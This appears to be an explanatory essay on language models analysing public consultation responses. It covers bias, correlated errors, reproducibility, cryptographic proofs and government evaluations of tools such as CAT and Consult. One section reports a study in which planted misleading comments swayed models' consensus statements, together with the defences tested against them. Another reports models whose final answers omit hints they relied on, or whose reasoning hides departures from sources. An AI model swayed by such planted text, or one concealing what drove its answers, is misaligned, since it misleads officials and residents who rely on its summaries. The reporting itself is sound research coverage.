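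The researchers associate such biases with the training data, but did not test this explanation. They also did not adjust for the length or clarity of the speeches, so some of the slant could come from how members of different parties speak. This kind of slant is hard for readers to notice because both sides appear in the summary and every sentence may be accurate, even though one side's arguments are more complete.

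Models also gave less accurate summaries of speeches in languages with fewer Wikipedia articles. Cunningham and colleagues used the number of articles to estimate how much text models learn from in each language, which varies widely. To the researchers' surprise, the gap remained even when the models read the Parliament's official English translations. One possible reason is that translators often worked through a third language and lost details. Another is that the software that compares summaries with speeches may work less well in these languages, in which case part of the gap is measurement error. Speaking order had a larger effect than language.

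A prepared speech in a smaller language is very different from a hurried comment in dialect or with many spelling mistakes. A study of tweets by Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), which Ma cites, is closer to the second case. When they sorted the tweets by dialect before a model summarised them, the summary could favour whichever dialect came first. So a group can lose out because of where its comments appear in the prompt as well as how it writes. The council could test the effect of spelling by correcting it in 50 comments, changing nothing else, and counting how many move to a different theme.

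### Why several models help less than expected

If one model makes mistakes, the council could have three models sort each comment and accept the majority's answer. Suppose there are only two themes and each model is wrong about 10% of comments. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two models are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or when all three are:

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028$$

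The council would then misfile 28 comments in a thousand instead of 100. But if all three models are wrong about the same comments, the majority vote still misfiles 100, and the two extra models add cost without reducing errors. If the three act as a single model on half of the comments and err independently on the other half, the council would misfile 64 in a thousand.

Measurements suggest that different models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. In a second set of 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company had more errors in common, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A council that combines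 the best models available therefore cannot count on their mistakes cancelling out.

A majority vote of several models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of legal questions correctly, while a majority vote of all 15 answered only 84.3% correctly. If each model had been right just 75% of the time but their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. Instead, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a council that doesn't know the correct answer cannot tell which one.

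Models can also share errors that they make consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. The models shared some wrong answers that each gave with high confidence. The paper warns that agreement between models from different companies is not evidence of correctness. Its sample is small and at least one comparison was not statistically significant, but the warning is consistent with the larger studies.

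All these tests offered a fixed set of answers, much like a fixed list of themes. Free summaries are harder to compare, because someone must decide which points they have in common before taking a majority vote. Using one model to check another has the same weakness as voting. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared errors as correct. Disagreement between models is more useful, because it helps officials choose which comments to read. If two models file comment 417 under different themes, at least one of them is wrong or the comment is ambiguous.

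### Text written to mislead the model

The distortions described so far can occur without bad intent, but participants can also write comments to influence the model rather than to express an opinion. The thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* measures the effect of such comments, using 62 policy questions and participants' opinions from the Habermas Machine experiment. In each small group, it replaced one person's opinion with misleading text, had seven models write consensus statements, and checked whether each statement's position (for the proposal, against it or ambiguous) had changed.

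A single misleading text often changed the outcome, especially where opinion was evenly divided. When the text favoured a proposal, 79% of the statements that had been ambiguous came out in favour, compared with 58% of those that had been against. When it opposed the proposal, 49% of the ambiguous statements and 35% of the favourable ones turned against it. The model has no clear majority to follow when a group is divided, so manipulation works best where it could most easily decide the result. In nearly all the models, manipulation also worked better when it supported the positions of right-wing unionist parties than those of left-wing parties that favour independence. This is the opposite of the slant in the parliamentary summaries, so models do not always favour the same side.

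These were small, cheap models, and larger ones may be harder to mislead. The groups were also small, so one person supplied a large share of the text. In a consultation with a thousand comments, a single comment would probably have less effect, but an organised campaign could submit many of them.

The thesis then added three defences to one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, one after another:

| Defences in place | Share of statements with the wrong position |
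|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A filter that removes suspicious text | 47.7% |
| The filter, and a conversion of each opinion into a position with a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Both of these, and training the model to count the positions before it writes | 20.2% |

The filter caught over 99% of the misleading texts and removed no genuine opinions, yet the share of wrong statements fell by only ten percentage points. Most of the remaining errors must have had another cause. According to the thesis, models without special training are bad at working out what the majority thinks, and training the model to count brought the largest improvement. Ordinary software can count positions without training, so a council could have it do this by a published rule and use the model only to write the text.

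Even when nobody was trying to mislead the model, the full set of defences changed the position taken in about 15% of its statements. The filter's success may not last, because anyone who can study a public filter can look for text that gets past it. The thesis suggests limiting the damage as well as trying to prevent it, for example by producing statements for small groups first and then combining them, so that a misleading comment initially affects only its own group's statement.

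## Can anyone repeat, explain or inspect the model's computation?

One argument that language models are in tension with democratic demands starts from Grossi's definition of transparency as being able to easily replicate the process behind an outcome. The second step is that nobody can in practice repeat a language model's computation, even with the random numbers it used, because the computation involves trillions of parameters. The third is that if nobody can repeat a computation, nobody can justify its result to a citizen, even in principle.

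Random draws, rounding and companies' control over the models make a language model's computation hard to repeat, though engineers now have remedies for much of this. The model's size rules out repeating the computation by hand, but a computer can repeat it. Outsiders cannot reproduce Polis's groups either, although the arithmetic is simple, because they lack the intermediate results.

### Why the same prompt can give different text

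A formula generates the random draws that pick each token, or piece of text. It starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same draws. At temperature 0 there are no draws, so one would expect the same text every time.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of a Qwen model at temperature 0, all with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Each token depends on the ones before it, so small differences like this one grow.

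The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. Comment 417 can therefore be assigned to a different theme because other people were using the service at the same time.

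*The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that setting a seed does not prevent these differences between runs, because the seed controls only the random draws. Storing more digits makes the differences rarer but does not rule them out, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Some models send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, and *DiFR* (2025) notes that other users' text can affect which subnetworks process a given token.

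Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server and found that the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 maths problems, or 2.5%. At that rate, 25 of the council's thousand comments would change theme. The real number would probably be lower, because a worked solution contains many tokens that could differ and a theme label only a few. But moving eight comments was enough to put deliveries ahead of parking.

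Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that a customer using a company's hosted model receives only text, and cannot tell which model produced it or whether the provider used a more compressed version than it advertised. The provider can also change or withdraw the model, and a council that relied on it could not then reproduce an earlier output, even with a complete record of prompts and seeds.

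### How to make a model repeatable

Adding the numbers in an order that does not depend on the batch fixes the rounding problem. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. But the method is slower, and in a separate test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42.

Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes intended to give repeatable results. In January 2026, *LLM-42* still described such methods as a poor fit for real services. In one test, a single request that required a repeatable answer cut the speed of the whole batch by 56%. By November, Xin and colleagues had greatly reduced the slowdown by keeping the fast methods of calculation and fixing only the choices that depend on the batch. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing modes.

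Even those modes do not always work. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, had servers process the same text in different ways, such as alone and in a batch, and compared the scores of all possible next tokens. With Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, every repeatable mode they tried gave some different scores in every kind of test. The comparison counted even a difference in the last digit, so many of these differences would not change the output's wording. The researchers' own system gave identical scores in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they used verification software to prove that it would do so under stated assumptions. Their system is slower than the programs' normal modes.

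| Why a second run can differ | What the council can do |
|---|---|
| Random draws | Set the temperature to 0, or publish the seed |
| Rounding that depends on other users' requests | Use software that fixes the order of the additions |
| Different chips, software or settings | Record the exact versions, and rerun on the same ones |
| A provider that changes or withdraws the model | Keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights |

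Downloadable weights make the biggest difference to who can repeat the computation. Only the company can repeat a hosted model's computation, but if the weights can be downloaded, the council can keep a copy that nobody else can alter, and a university or newspaper can rerun the analysis. *DiFR* describes the check as simple when the model, software and device are the same, because it only requires running the model once and seeing whether the results are identical.

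So Grossi's second step no longer holds for a council that chooses its model and software with care. The word "easily" in the definition of transparency is still a problem, because few residents have anything like the four data-centre processors that Xin and colleagues used to run models with 30 and 70 billion parameters. But no resident can recount a national election alone, and most people are content that rival parties can watch the count. If residents on both sides of the dispute about cars can find someone to rerun the model, that seems a reasonable substitute for rerunning it themselves, though it is weaker than a list of themes that anyone can recount in a spreadsheet.

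Repeating an analysis also can't show whether a council chose the seed to get the result it wanted. A council could run the model with a hundred seeds and publish the seed that produced the list of themes it liked best. Everyone who reran the analysis would get the same list. Solberg's system guards against this by calculating the seed from the prompt, a fingerprint of the weights and a number that the customer supplies. A council could draw this number in public after the consultation closes, once it has published its prompts and the order of the comments. If it drew the number before publishing them, it could try different prompts until it got a list it liked.

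Even an honest rerun does not explain an output, and the definition that Qin and colleagues use does not cover correctness. Exact repetition can also hide borderline comments, which officials could otherwise recognise because they move between themes from one run to the next. The council can still find these comments by running the model with several seeds and reading the ones that move.

### Proving that the stated model produced the text

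*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a more modest goal than explanation, called procedural regularity. An authority should apply the same procedure to everyone and should not have designed it to disadvantage a particular person. The paper proposes that authorities use cryptography to demonstrate this, even when they have good reason to keep the procedure secret. The authority first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that stops matching if anyone changes the procedure. With each decision, it then supplies a proof that the committed procedure produced the result.

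When the procedure is a language model, the proof has to cover billions of multiplications and additions. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main technique, called sumcheck, which reduces a sum of $2^n$ terms to $n$ short rounds. In each round, the checker sends a random challenge and the prover has to answer with a simple polynomial that fits all the earlier answers. A sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. A prover who started from a false total is almost certain to fail in one of them, and the checker never has to add up the terms.

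Proofs of this kind used to be slow. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes almost 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Two much faster systems appeared in November 2026. Solberg's Sable works on three Qwen models with about 30 billion parameters each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and its collaborators tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second, while an earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

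| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Longest text tested | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Computing time, compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | About 72 to 94 times |
| Size of a proof | 106 to 477 MiB | About 19 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 19 to 56 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Covers random draws | Yes | No |
| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |

(The two overheads have different baselines, so they do not show which system is more efficient.)

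The price of the proofs is already modest for a small consultation. Solberg puts it at 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. If the council sorted each of its thousand comments in a separate request of that length, the proofs would cost about $64, take one graphics processor 26 hours and fill about 140 gigabytes. Drafting the list of themes would be harder, because a thousand comments of 50 words each come to more than 60,000 tokens, and the council would have to process them in smaller groups.

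The proofs also apply only to a slightly modified version of the model, because both systems replace the ordinary arithmetic that causes the rounding problem with whole-number arithmetic. In Solberg's test on Qwen2.5-32B, the two versions had the same most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and maths, so they seem about as capable. But a council that wanted proofs would have to use the whole-number version for the consultation itself and measure that version's accuracy.

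A valid proof shows that a stated model produced a stated text from a stated prompt. The proof is valid even if the model wrongly filed a comment about wheelchair access under parking. It also doesn't show that the prompt contained every comment residents sent, or that its instructions were fair. Solberg warns that the checker must see the whole prompt, including any instructions the provider added. According to Solberg, FlashProve accepts a reply that someone has cut short as a valid shorter reply, so a list of themes could lose its last few entries and still pass. A company could also commit to a model it had trained to favour one side. A council can reduce this risk by choosing a model that was public before the consultation began.

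Xia and colleagues mention two methods that take less computation than proofs. Special hardware can certify which program ran, which is fast but requires trust in the manufacturer. Statistical fingerprints of the computation give weaker guarantees. If the model's weights are downloadable, the council could let others rerun it. Proofs are most useful where the weights are secret or the checker has no suitable hardware. FlashProve is a research prototype, however, and a council cannot expect an answer from an ordinary commercial service to come with a proof.

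These systems weaken the link that Grossi draws between repeating and justifying. A resident with an ordinary computer can now check in about 20 seconds a computation that she could never repeat. The check can confirm as well as a rerun would that nobody swapped the model or altered its answer, but neither would explain why the model assigned her comment to parking.

### Does the stated reasoning show what drove the answer?

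Many models now write out a chain of thought, text that works through a problem before the answer. If this text showed what drove the answer, the council could publish it as an explanation. Researchers often test whether it does by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

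Often it does not. In experiments by Chen and colleagues (2025), which *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites, reasoning models mentioned the hints they relied on less than 20% of the time. Newer studies have separated the reasoning from the final answer that users see:

| Study and models | Reasoning mentions the hint | Final answer mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), open-weight reasoning models | 87.5% | 28.6% |
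| *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| *Lie to Me*, Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| *Lie to Me*, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

These percentages come from keyword searches, so they only roughly measure the gap. A reasoning text can also mention a hint without indicating that it affected the answer. *Lie to Me* used two more careful methods to judge whether the reasoning was faithful, which gave 69.7% and 82.6%, and their results differed most for hints that encouraged the model to flatter the user. The gap between reasoning and answer is still too wide to be explained by the choice of method. This gap matters for consultations because tools like the UK government's *Consult* record a short reason with each result, which is closer to the final answer than to the full reasoning. A council that wants to investigate errors should keep the full reasoning text where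 it is available, as it is with open-weight reasoning models.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes the standard interpretation of these tests. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and that searching for particular words can mislead. The objection is fair because any short explanation leaves out some causes. An official who files a comment under parking because it mentions kerbs may not add that the previous three comments were also about parking. But the omission matters when residents would object to the missing cause, such as "a professor said so". The paper's tests used small models, with three to eight billion parameters, on science and general knowledge questions.

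A model's written reasoning seems more trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model could not do the task without it. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes evidence that answers depend more on the written steps when problems require more computation. In a consultation, a current model can probably assign a two-line comment to a theme without writing anything down first, so its stated reason may have little to do with the result.

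A model's reasoning may also fail to reveal that its summary departs from the source. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) studied cases in which models departed from the sources they were supposed to represent. With opposing sources, GPT-4o's reasoning typically discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. A Claude model's reasoning more often looked responsible, but it addressed safety instead of faithfulness. Someone who read that reasoning without the original instruction would not notice the substitution. In a consultation, a model might soften residents' angry demands in this way and produce a sensible paragraph about balance. However, when a model's reasoning explicitly aimed at faithfulness, its output was almost always faithful.

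A council can test the reason a model gives for an output. Suppose the model's stated reason for filing comment 417 under parking is that the comment mentions a kerb. An official can delete the mention of the kerb and run the model again. If the comment stays under parking, the stated reason was at best incomplete. Repeatable software helps because the official can be sure that any change comes from the edit and not from the load on the server.

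### What can researchers see inside the model?

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model directly. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit exactly. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's writing, and its actual method from practice.

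Anthropic reported in 2025 that this tracing method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts, and that a person needed a few hours to understand the trace for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, understanding the traces for the council's thousand comments would take 3,000 hours. Better tools have probably reduced the time since then, but their traces may still be incomplete.

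A probe is a small program that learns to predict something, such as the model's final answer, from the numbers inside the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes research from 2026 in which probes showed that models had settled on an answer early and then went on producing reasoning. No reader could have learned this from the text alone. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change something inside the model and see how the output responds. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes a method that removes the information in a reasoning step from the model's parameters and measures how much the prediction changes.

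As of late 2026, researchers can trace some mechanisms, detect some kinds of information and test specific suspicions. The most complete accounts of how parameters work still come from very small models, such as the four-layer one that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart. Nobody can fully explain why a large model put a particular comment in a particular theme. Inspection may be more useful for checking whether a model has a general tendency, such as treating spelling mistakes as a sign of hostility. Researchers could look for such a pattern in a model with downloadable weights, but they would need the company's help to do so with a closed model.

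### Are officials any less opaque?

Defenders of models can reply that people are opaque too. Nobody can rerun a policy advisor's reading of comment 417 or trace it through the advisor's brain. If only repeatable processes could be justified to citizens, no decision that relied on an official's judgement could be justified. Democracies have always relied on such judgements, so this is a strong objection to Grossi's third step.

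People's stated reasons are also unreliable. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. A model makes much the same mistake if it favours the first comments in a prompt but gives some other reason for its summary.

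The model is easier to examine than an official in one respect. A council can show it the same thousand comments in ten different orders and measure the effect of the order overnight. An official would remember the comments from the first reading. Because models can be tested so easily, their biases may be better documented than those of the people they replace.

But an advisor's explanation can be useful even if it misdescribes how they made a decision, because it commits them to a rule. When a councillor asks why comment 417 is under parking, the advisor might answer that comments about kerbs belong there. The councillor can then dispute that rule, or object if the next comment about kerbs goes somewhere else. A model's stated reason creates no such commitment, because nothing carries over to the next request unless someone adds it to the prompt. A careless or biased advisor can also lose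 their job, which gives them a reason to take care.

Grossi could therefore answer that citizens accept opaque officials because officials have to defend what they decide. On that view, a council can use an opaque model if some official is prepared to answer for its output. The official can explain why the council chose this model, what the prompts were and how well the model did in tests. But to defend the treatment of comment 417, the official would have to read the comment.

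## What have governments disclosed about their use of models?

Residents can challenge an official's account of a model's output only if they have details of the model, its prompts and its tests. Governments vary widely in how much of this they publish. The UK has tested two consultation tools and published detailed results for both. Canada has named its models but published only one accuracy figure for them, without defining it.

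| | Consultation Analysis Tool, UK | Consult, UK | AI strategy consultation, Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models named | Google's Gemini family | GPT-4o | Command A, GPT-5 nano, Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash |
| Prompts | Not in the evaluation | Published with the code | Not published |
| Accuracy | Several measures for each question | Several measures for each consultation | "At least" 90%, undefined |
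| Comparison with people who had not seen the tool's answers | Yes, on 11 questions | Apparently, in an early test on three questions | None reported |

### How the transport department's tool works

The UK's Department for Transport runs about 55 consultations a year. It built the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute for data science and AI. The tool had analysed about 200,000 responses by the time the department published its *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025).

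The tool first drafts a list of themes by calling a model several times. Each call acts as a separate "analyst" that reads the responses in batches and in a different random order. Further calls merge similar themes into one list. The tool also looks for "golden insights", points that only a few people raise but that may matter for policy, and writes a comment to justify each theme.

Officials then read a random sample of responses and correct the list of themes. They can remove, reword, merge or split themes, or add new ones. A calculator suggests how many responses to read. For 5,000 responses and 15 themes, each raised in at least 5% of responses, it recommends 120, which gives a 95% chance that every theme appears in the sample at least once.

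A random sample can easily miss rarer points. If ten of the town council's thousand comments were about access for disabled drivers, a random sample of 120 would miss all ten about 28% of the time. The officials would then depend on the tool having listed the point.

Finally, several models classify each response, and the tool applies a theme only if a majority of them assign it. The Department for Transport found that this improved accuracy, especially in ranking the themes. But all the models came from the Gemini family, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

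### Accuracy with and without sight of the tool's answers

The evaluation includes two kinds of test. In the blind test, people and the tool analysed the same responses separately. In live consultations, officials started from the tool's answers and changed the ones they disagreed with.

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the tool's themes that the person also chose) with recall (the share of the person's themes that the tool found):

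$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose an official assigns a comment to parking and deliveries, and the tool assigns it to parking, deliveries and benches. Precision is 2/3, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.8. If there are 12 themes on the list, the official and the tool agree on 11 of 12 yes-or-no choices, or 92%. This agreement rate tends to be high because most themes don't apply to most comments. A tool that assigned no themes would still agree with the official on 10 of the 12 choices, but its F1 would be 0.

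| | Blind test | Live consultations |
|---|---|---|
| People's themes that the tool found | 75% | 90% |
| F1 for assigning themes to responses | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agreement on all yes-or-no choices | 93% | 98% |
| Responses used to test the assignments | About 9,100 | 720 |

People tend to accept a suggestion already in front of them, which probably explains some of the gap between the columns. The two tests also used different questions, and the officials in the live consultations knew the policy area, so the gap does not measure this tendency precisely. The blind figures are the better guide to how often the tool would agree with someone who read the responses independently.

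In the blind test, only half of the themes the tool generated matched a theme that people had identified. The others could be real points that people missed or considered unimportant, or they could be made up. The evaluation does not distinguish between these possibilities, because another model did the matching.

The blind test was also less realistic than it might seem, because only about 600 of the responses came from a real consultation. Paid online workers wrote the rest, and other workers labelled them. The tool agreed with the labellers slightly more than they agreed with each other. But on the one blind question with comparable figures for the department's own researchers, the tool agreed with a researcher less (0.60) than two researchers agreed with each other (0.77). The scores are corrected for chance, and 1 would be perfect agreement. This comparison covered only 50 responses,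 so it is weak evidence, but a council would presumably care more about agreement with trained researchers than with online workers.

The F1 of 0.75 also doesn't count themes the tool would have missed, because the evaluators gave it a list that people had written. In a 2024 study by Francis and colleagues, which the Department for Transport cites, models had to use their own lists, and the best F1 was 0.45. In a live consultation, officials correct the tool's list before it assigns themes, which should prevent much of this error.

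The tool gives officials a range for each theme's share of responses, calculated by drawing new samples from the responses 1,000 times. For the town council's 212 comments about parking, the range would be roughly 187 to 237. This shows how much the number might vary if a different but similar set of residents had replied. It does not account for the model's mistakes, so the range would be just as wide if the model had wrongly included 20 comments under parking and wrongly left out another 20. The developers had hoped to treat low model confidence as a warning of mistakes, but confidence appeared to be near its maximum for every assignment they tested, including those that reviewers considered wrong.

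### Did the tool treat some groups worse?

The evaluators compared the tool's accuracy across groups using answers from about 1,200 paid online workers to three questions. They found no evidence that the tool was systematically less accurate for any group they could analyse. Age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender and main language together explained almost none of the variation in accuracy. Accuracy scores were less than three percentage points higher for Asian and mixed-ethnicity respondents than for white respondents. They were about one point lower for people whose main language was not English, a difference that was not statistically significant.

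This is somewhat reassuring, but people who do paid tasks online probably write reasonably fluent English. The sample included only seven people without formal qualifications and 11 aged 70 or over, too few to analyse. The test also covered only the assignment of themes, so it would not have detected a failure by the tool to propose a theme that mattered mostly to older people.

The evaluators tested whether the tool was systematically less accurate for specific demographic groups and found no evidence that it was. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* misreported this result, saying the report states that it was. Anyone can correct the mistake because the report is public and includes the full results for each group.

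The evaluation also shows that accuracy varied a lot between questions in the blind test, with F1 scores from 0.62 to 0.90. But outsiders cannot repeat any of the tests, because the evaluation contains no prompts or code. The developers found that small changes to the prompts affected the results, and they had to rewrite and retest the prompts whenever they upgraded the model. The published scores therefore apply only to a particular combination of models and prompts that outsiders cannot see. The department and the Turing Institute were also evaluating a tool they had built themselves.

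### What did Consult do for the water review?

In 2025 the Independent Water Commission reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the AI tool Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to the review into themes in about two hours, for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results.

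Twenty-two hours works out to about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts cannot have read them all. *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*, by the Incubator for AI, the government team that builds Consult, reports a median checking time of 23 seconds per response in an earlier Scottish consultation. At that speed, the experts could have checked about 3,400 responses in 22 hours. The Independent Water Commission (2025) confirms that the comparison with human reviewers used a sample.

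It is also unclear what the 50,000 refers to, because the government's announcement does not define a "response". The commission counted 50,114 submissions, of which 1,769 came directly through its website, by email or by post, and 48,345 came through four campaigns. Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities individually, and the commission considered two of the campaigns separately because their format did not match its questions. Consult may therefore have sorted only some of the submissions. The 50,000 could instead be answers to individual questions, of which the form had 73.

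The commission's own summary is more useful to an outsider. It shows how many people answered each question, how common the main themes were, and where campaigns greatly increased the numbers. For example, 361 people explained why they had chosen "other" as their top priority for the water system, and 19% of them mentioned nationalisation. A reader can work out that this is about 70 people and judge the finding accordingly.

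### The comparison between 83% and 55%

The government also announced that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favours Consult, because its results could match either group's, while each group's could match only the other's.

The Incubator for AI's *Insights* page, which summarises the team's evaluations, has fairer figures. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64% to 69% of responses, which is 9 to 14 percentage points above 55%, instead of 28.

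These figures also show how often Consult matched both groups. If one group agreed with it on 64% of responses and the other on 69%, and at least one of them did on 83%, then both did on

$$64\% + 69\% - 83\% = 50\%$$

The two groups agreed with each other on 55% of responses, so they agreed with each other but not with Consult on only about 5% of all responses. Consult may have been right whenever the answer was clear, but the same pattern would appear if both groups tended to leave its suggestions unchanged. In DSIT's early test, the model matched the senior advisor's themes less often than either human did. The better results since then could be due to the way people reviewed Consult's answers, but they could also be due to changes in Consult itself.

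The live evaluations produced these scores:

| Consultation | Responses that reviewers left unchanged | F1 between Consult and reviewers | F1 between reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 60% | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water | 64–69% | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 73% | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The benefits consultation provides the most evidence. In the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed almost 88,000 answers to 17 questions. Their corrections changed the ranking of the common themes little: themes moved by half a place on average, and only four of 140 moved more than two places. Reviewers also changed the themes about as often for disabled respondents (27.0% of answers) as for others (27.6%).

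The comparison between Consult and people is less convincing because the two scores came from different phases. The score of 0.71 between reviewers came from the first phase, in which two people checked each answer. Policy experts then gave feedback on the list of themes. The score of 0.82 came from the second phase, in which one person checked each answer. Clearer themes could have raised agreement between people as well, but nobody measured it again.

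Results for a separate set of campaign responses suggest that this could matter. In the first phase, two reviewers scored 0.48 when compared with each other. Consult scored slightly lower when compared with each of them, at 0.46 and 0.42, though the margins of error overlapped. In the second phase, Consult's score rose to 0.86. The Incubator for AI takes this as a sign that Consult may do better than people, but it did not measure how well reviewers agreed with each other in that phase.

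DSIT acknowledges that the model's decision-making is opaque. Its main safeguard is that officials should combine the output with their own expertise, which takes time that the two-hour figure does not include. When the department used the tool on 800 responses about digital inclusion, officials still had to read every response to write the full report, according to the Incubator for AI. In September 2026, Consult was still being tested on a small number of live consultations, and the Incubator for AI planned a wider release for 2027.

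### Canada's 90% success rate

Canada's innovation ministry asked the public about a new AI strategy in October 2025 and received more than 11,000 submissions, containing over 64,000 responses. The ministry used models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to sort the responses into themes and subthemes, according to BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*. Officials checked the work at several stages to make sure the system had "at least a 90% success rate". The ministry did not publish the prompts or explain what counted as a success.

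The British results show how much a success rate depends on how success is defined. In the transport department's blind test, the tool and people agreed on 93% of yes-or-no choices, but the F1 score for the same work was 0.75. In the benefits consultation, reviewers left 73% of Consult's answers unchanged. A government could describe any of these figures as a success rate. The ministry's figure would also be more informative if the ministry had disclosed whether its reviewers saw the models' answers before giving their own.

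Even if exactly 90% of the responses were assigned to the right theme, about 6,400 would be under the wrong one. The ministry has not disclosed whether the errors were concentrated in particular themes.

The official summary gives readers little to check this against. It reports that respondents "strongly emphasized" the need to attract and keep AI talent, and that they worried about privacy, jobs and the environment. But it does not give the number of people who raised each point, so readers cannot tell whether a concern came from most respondents or from a few hundred. The missing counts matter because the respondents were not typical Canadians. More than a third of those who disclosed their industry worked in IT, technology or cybersecurity.

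The ministry also received 32 reports from the 28 members of an expert task force. These are easier to compare with the summary because one person can read them all. Jaxson Khan, a former policy adviser to the ministry who now runs Aperture AI, looked through some of them. BetaKit quotes his conclusion that the experts' diagnosis was "often remarkably consistent, but the prescriptions are not". The experts disagreed, for instance, about whether Canada should pick winning companies or support a broad range of them, and whether it should move fast or take time to build trust.

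The official summary calls for "a balanced approach" that encourages innovation while protecting sovereignty, ethics and public trust. People on both sides of those disagreements could accept that sentence. Models tend to produce this kind of bland consensus, but officials write such sentences too, and nothing the ministry published shows whether a model or an official wrote this one. Khan's reading covers only some of the expert reports and none of the 64,000 public responses, so it cannot show how accurately the models sorted the responses.

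### Accurate counts of fake responses

A model that sorts every response correctly can still misrepresent public opinion if the responses are fake. In October 2023 the UK government began consulting on smoking and vaping, including restrictions on disposable vapes, and received 118,756 responses. According to a *Mirror* report on a University of Edinburgh study, quoted in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026), the health department had identified 76% of them, more than 90,000, as fraudulent. Almost all the fake responses opposed the restrictions on disposable vapes in their multiple-choice answers.

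The department removed the fake responses, and 79.6% of the valid ones supported the plans. If it had counted the fakes, and all of them had opposed the plans, support would have appeared to be about 19%:

$$\frac{0.24 \times 118{,}756 \times 0.796}{118{,}756} \approx 0.19$$

Counting those answers did not require a language model, and using one to count more carefully could not have corrected the result. The department analysed the written comments with a statistical method that groups them by topic, and officials read sample quotations to name the topics, as the Department for Transport notes in its review of other tools. Even if every step after collection had been accurate, the result could still have been wrong about what the public wanted.

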